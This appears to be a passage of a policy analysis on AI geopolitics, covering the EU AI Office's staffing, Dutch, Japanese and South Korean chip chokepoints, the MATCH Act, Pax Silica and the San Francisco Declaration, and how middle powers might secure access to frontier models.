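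The AI Office is short of staff. It told Soares that it had 145 employees, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for them. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament say that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

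If the Commission cannot check a developer's tests, the developer can satisfy the law with paperwork alone, and Washington gets much of what it wanted without a repeal. But Washington does not set the AI Office's budget or salaries. European governments could fix both, and their failure to do so before the Commission's powers took effect looks more like ordinary neglect than giving in to American pressure.

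Fear of American retaliation may still make the Commission slower to use its powers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. This risk did not stop the Commission from fining Google in July, though that was a competition case. Under the AI Act, the Commission has so far only asked questions, which carries little risk of retaliation. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be riskier, though the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November may have reduced the risk somewhat. The Financial Times reported that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would also make a global agreement on AI more likely.

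## Allies that hold part of the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea depend on American AI chips and models, but American chip companies also depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply other chipmaking tools and materials, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. American dependence on these suppliers ought to help the three governments resist American demands, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted their companies' sales to China at Washington's request. These restrictions are security conditions and do not involve testing models or reporting incidents.

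### What a chokepoint adds to the threat model

In the threat model, a supplier's threat is credible only if K (its own loss from carrying it out) is smaller than V (what the partner's compliance is worth to it). An ally with a chokepoint can retaliate. If retaliation would cost the supplier R, and the supplier puts its probability at q, the condition becomes

K + q × R < V

At the model's starting point, K is 20 and V is 30. If R is 100, the supplier should back down once it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in ten. A chokepoint can therefore protect an ally even if the supplier thinks the ally probably won't use it.

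An ally that withheld its part of the supply chain would also hurt itself. ASML earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe, and its most advanced machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). A Dutch ban on those sales would ruin the country's most important technology company and eventually reduce the supply of chips that Europe buys. If Washington concludes that the Dutch would almost certainly not impose a ban, it can ignore the harm one would do.

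An ally can more plausibly refuse to help. Washington cannot keep chipmaking tools from China by restricting only American companies, because Chinese factories can buy from Dutch and Japanese companies. Refusing costs the ally nothing directly and even earns it money. But refusing works only as long as Washington cannot restrict the ally's companies without the ally's consent.

### Dutch and Japanese concessions

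ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water. Chinese factories can make AI chips with immersion machines, but only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

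During Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by amuseonx, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The account mentions no threat. The Dutch may have found the intelligence convincing or wanted to avoid a quarrel with the country that guarantees their defence.

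In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted American sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The Atlantic Council describes these controls as coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, but neither ally had matching rules at the time. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. That July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, without naming China as the target. The Dutch extended their own controls to the best immersion lithography machines in September.

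Both governments made real concessions, but they left a lot of trade untouched. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, as they bought older immersion machines while they still could. Washington responded by claiming the right to license two of those older models. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control over the licences for both models by adopting the restriction that the United States had already imposed.

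| Date | American action | Allied concession | What China could still get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Pompeo's appeal over one sale | The Dutch stopped exports of EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| 2022–2023 | Controls on American companies, then talks with both allies | Dutch licences for the best immersion machines; Japanese licences for 23 types of tool | Older immersion machines and servicing |
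| 2023–2024 | American licences for two older ASML models | Dutch licences for the same models | Sales that The Hague approved, and servicing |
| 2026 | A bill covering all immersion machines and their servicing | None from the Dutch by early December | Undecided |

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Suppose ASML wants to sell an immersion machine to a factory owned by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Under the rule that failed to stop the EUV sale, American officials have jurisdiction only if the value of the machine's American parts is at least a set share of its price.

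Under the foreign direct product rule, the test is instead whether the machine was produced with specified American technology or software, or contains a chip that was. A modern lithography machine contains many chips, and most chip factories use some American tools. If the machine meets the test and its buyer or destination is on the American list, ASML needs a licence from BIS, even though a Dutch company built it in the Netherlands and would ship it directly to China.

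Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from a Dutch regional broadcaster, points out that the Match Act does not overrule Dutch law. ASML could hold a valid Dutch licence and still break American law by shipping a machine. It would then risk losing American parts and facing penalties in the United States, where it has factories and customers.

Trump used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips with American tools, stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Biden administration extended the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not exports from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The exemption rewarded the two allies for cooperating and left their governments in charge of licensing. It also put pressure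 on them, since Washington could take it away if their controls fell too far behind American ones.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give Washington 150 days to negotiate matching controls with its allies and could extend that period by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign chipmaking equipment on its own. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the restrictions would also cover repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, and that officials would normally refuse licences.

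The servicing ban may matter more than the ban on sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output of usable chips would fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be more than €4.5 billion a year.

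The Dutch government rejected the bill. In November it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed." The government wants to keep deciding case by case which sales to allow. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The EU and France also objected to the bill. None of the reported responses included a threat to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese chipmakers.

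Lobbying had not stopped the bill by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The domestic cost is lower than it was for the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it would fall on ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which have less influence in Congress than Nvidia had in 2025. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials would also lose some Chinese sales, but the bill would stop foreign competitors from taking business that American law already forbids them. A statutory deadline also makes the threat more credible because it leaves less to the president's judgment, much as it did with the nuclear sanctions of the 1970s.

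For the same reason, the president would have less to offer in return. amuseonx objects that Congress would be telling Jetten in advance which Dutch offers Trump could legally accept. The House version expressly forbids officials to use its waiver to accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect, so an ally would have little reason to adopt partial measures.

The Dutch can also argue that Washington has been inconsistent. It let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales of chipmaking machines there, and in 2025 Trump suspended a wider export restriction for a year as part of a deal with Beijing. An ally might reasonably fear that it would lose business permanently for a policy that Washington could trade away. This argument was somewhat weaker by December 2026, because Nvidia had stopped selling its H200 chips to China and Congress was preparing to tighten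 the rules on chips as well.

It is also unclear how much the bill would slow China. By one estimate, Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, and SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips. Cutting off spare parts and new machines would hurt that production. But Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and a wider ban would send them more customers.

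### South Korea's memory chips

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the only other large producer is the American company Micron. South Korea also buys the finished processors. On 31 October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 of them. The government was to get about 50,000, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai up to 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver 60,000.

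Nvidia gained a large order from South Korea, whose memory chips it cannot easily replace, and South Korea gained enough compute for an ambitious national programme. The announcement included no commitment on testing models. Because both sides benefited commercially, the deal is weak evidence that either used its position to extract concessions from the other.

American officials used tariffs, rather than access to chips, to press South Korea over its digital rules. In a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, Seoul committed to ensure that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation, including rules on online platforms and network usage fees. The same agreement set a 15 per cent tariff on South Korean cars and included a South Korean pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States.

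South Korea's AI Basic Act nevertheless took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets extra duties for high-impact uses such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korean start-ups had said they were not ready, which is enough to explain the grace period without American pressure. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so American developers have far less reason to fight this law than the EU's law, which carries much larger fines.

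South Korea is also better placed than most allies to develop its own models. According to government figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The South Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, and the country's developers still train on Nvidia processors.

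### Pax Silica

Washington has tried to organise these allies through Pax Silica, a group that the UAE joined in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to VOA (2026). The group aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that might exploit them.

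The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit but did not sign the declaration, and it had still not joined by April 2026 despite repeated American invitations. It joined in June, along with Germany, Greece and the EU (XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*). France had initially opposed EU membership. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article in the French outlet Mediapart, called joining a form of vassalage, though it acknowledged that the declaration is not binding. Membership gave the Dutch no obvious protection, since Congress later advanced the MATCH Act.

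At the June summit, 35 signatories also endorsed a statement on AI opportunity. Its commitments include promoting regulation favourable to innovation (ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026). Helberg explained the idea behind it: "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*). American officials can cite the statement against new rules, though it does not stop a signatory from requiring safety tests.

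Washington may also want Pax Silica to be exclusive. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that tells the 35 signatories they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could equally cover an independent project by European and Asian allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

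### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial published about a week after the signing, still counted ten signatories. The four may have joined later, but nobody appears to have announced it.

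Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agree that they need to protect two things together. One is sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would help hostile states, and the other is the infrastructure AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, power and communications networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

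- policy that favours innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

None of these commitments is safety cooperation as defined here. The declaration contains no duty to evaluate a model, share test results or report an accident. The closest it comes is a reference to technology whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the signatories' security. The group on security and resilience could take up model testing if its members wanted to, but the declaration does not assign it that task.

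American officials were discussing those same subjects with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the two countries would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Their emergency channel was not yet operating. Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. Pax Silica has therefore not prevented its members from discussing safety with China, but they have had to do so outside the group.

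### Buying access with data centres

If individual allies get so little from their chokepoints, they need another way to secure chips and models. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, advises middle powers to import American frontier AI on negotiated terms. He thinks they lack the money, energy and chips to build their own, and that open-weight models are too uncertain a substitute. He identifies three dangers in relying on imports and proposes a remedy for each.

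The mildest danger is that a developer raises its prices, which a country can guard against by making it easy to switch developers. A more serious danger is that suppliers divert scarce computing power to customers they consider more important. Contracts with providers in several countries would help, as would some domestic data centres. The worst danger is a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks no country can fully protect itself against that at a reasonable price, but it can run its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home and help keep a weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, in business.

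In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that an ally could get better terms by helping an American developer build a large data centre quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the developer would guarantee the ally's companies the same models that it sells in the United States. He prefers contracts with developers to agreements with Washington, which can reopen them over issues such as food standards, as it did with Britain. If the US government later tried to restrict foreign access, the developer would have a financial reason to lobby for an exemption.

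The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless if the government ordered them to stop. Leicht replied that Washington is unlikely to consider a model too dangerous for allies if it lets every American company use it. He conceded that data centres would help allies less in getting access to restricted models, which would also require them to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China. This is a serious gap for safety cooperation, because foreign institutes most need to test restricted models such as Mythos.

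Leicht also estimates that the alternative, a joint frontier model built by European countries, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others, would cost about $500 billion over four years. By comparison, Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The countries could afford the joint project together, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay its share when the project has no clear customers and a high risk of American pressure to abandon it.

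A cheaper version would be to stay a few months behind the Americans and publish the models openly. Leicht thinks Washington would resist this too, partly for safety reasons. Everyone would have any dangerous ability an American developer discovered within a few months, so defenders would have only that long to prepare.

### Pooling chokepoints

The newsletter writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies negotiate together for access to frontier models before trying to build their own. They would bargain with Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese tools, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. If the coalition held together, its members would save $500 billion. If it later decided to build a model, it would already have the necessary political structure.

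guywj admits that ASML has given the Dutch almost no leverage so far, and has even attracted more American pressure. The reason he gives is that Washington can escalate a dispute into defence, finance or trade, where the Netherlands is much weaker. Pooling is meant to solve this by raising R, the damage that allies could do together. In the model, if R rises from 100 to 300, a one-in-thirty chance of retaliation is enough to deter the supplier instead of one in ten.

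But a coalition might also be less likely to retaliate than a single country, because every member has to go along. Japan and South Korea host American troops and face China and North Korea, while most European members rely on NATO. Washington could break up the group just by offering one important member better terms or reminding it that it relies on American protection. In 1976, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under that kind of pressure. An embargo on memory chips would be far more hostile to the United States than that purchase, so a South Korean threat to impose one is hard to believe.

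Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that allies need a credible alternative to depending on Washington, and identifies only China as one. If the United States refused them frontier AI, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far from politically acceptable today. Such sales would also worsen the security problem, since Washington restricts allied toolmakers mainly to keep their products from China. An ally that threatened to sell to China would probably lose American trust well before it gained any Chinese models.

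The Dutch government can use the same assets more modestly by declining to tighten its export controls, asking for early access to models as part of any new agreement, and demanding something in return for cooperation that Washington now takes for granted. Forethought suggests that allies could also use their influence to press for slower and safer AI development. Nothing reported about the Dutch negotiations suggests that The Hague has asked for early access or for slower, safer development, and it has instead used its influence to protect ASML's sales.

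### Building part of the supply chain

Brookings recommends that allies not treat chokepoints as weapons, because doing so would invite the confrontation with Washington that they should try to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. It proposes instead that Europe, Japan and South Korea build enough of their own capacity that no single supplier can stop their most important systems. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about having the best model.

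Public purchasing would provide much of the demand. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share committed to allied suppliers would exceed the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's planned AI data centres. Participating countries would share the cost of large training runs, data centres and testing. Joint testing would itself be safety cooperation, and the participants would have models they could examine without permission from Washington.

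The plan only partly reduces allies' dependence on the United States. Brookings' most promising example is Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, but it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and the US government could still restrict future shipments. Brookings expects that if allies tried to build a separate bloc, the US government would consider new licence conditions, tariffs or pressure through security relationships.

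In December 2026, ASML, Airbus, Siemens, Mistral and four other companies launched a coalition to develop European chips, data centres and industrial AI, at a summit that President Macron hosted and Jetten attended. ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral and plans to build computing capacity with it. At the same summit, Commission President von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

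The companies asked for looser European regulation, not subsidies. If Europe builds a larger AI industry to escape American pressure, more European companies may oppose the AI Act's duties on frontier developers, which few now have reason to fight.
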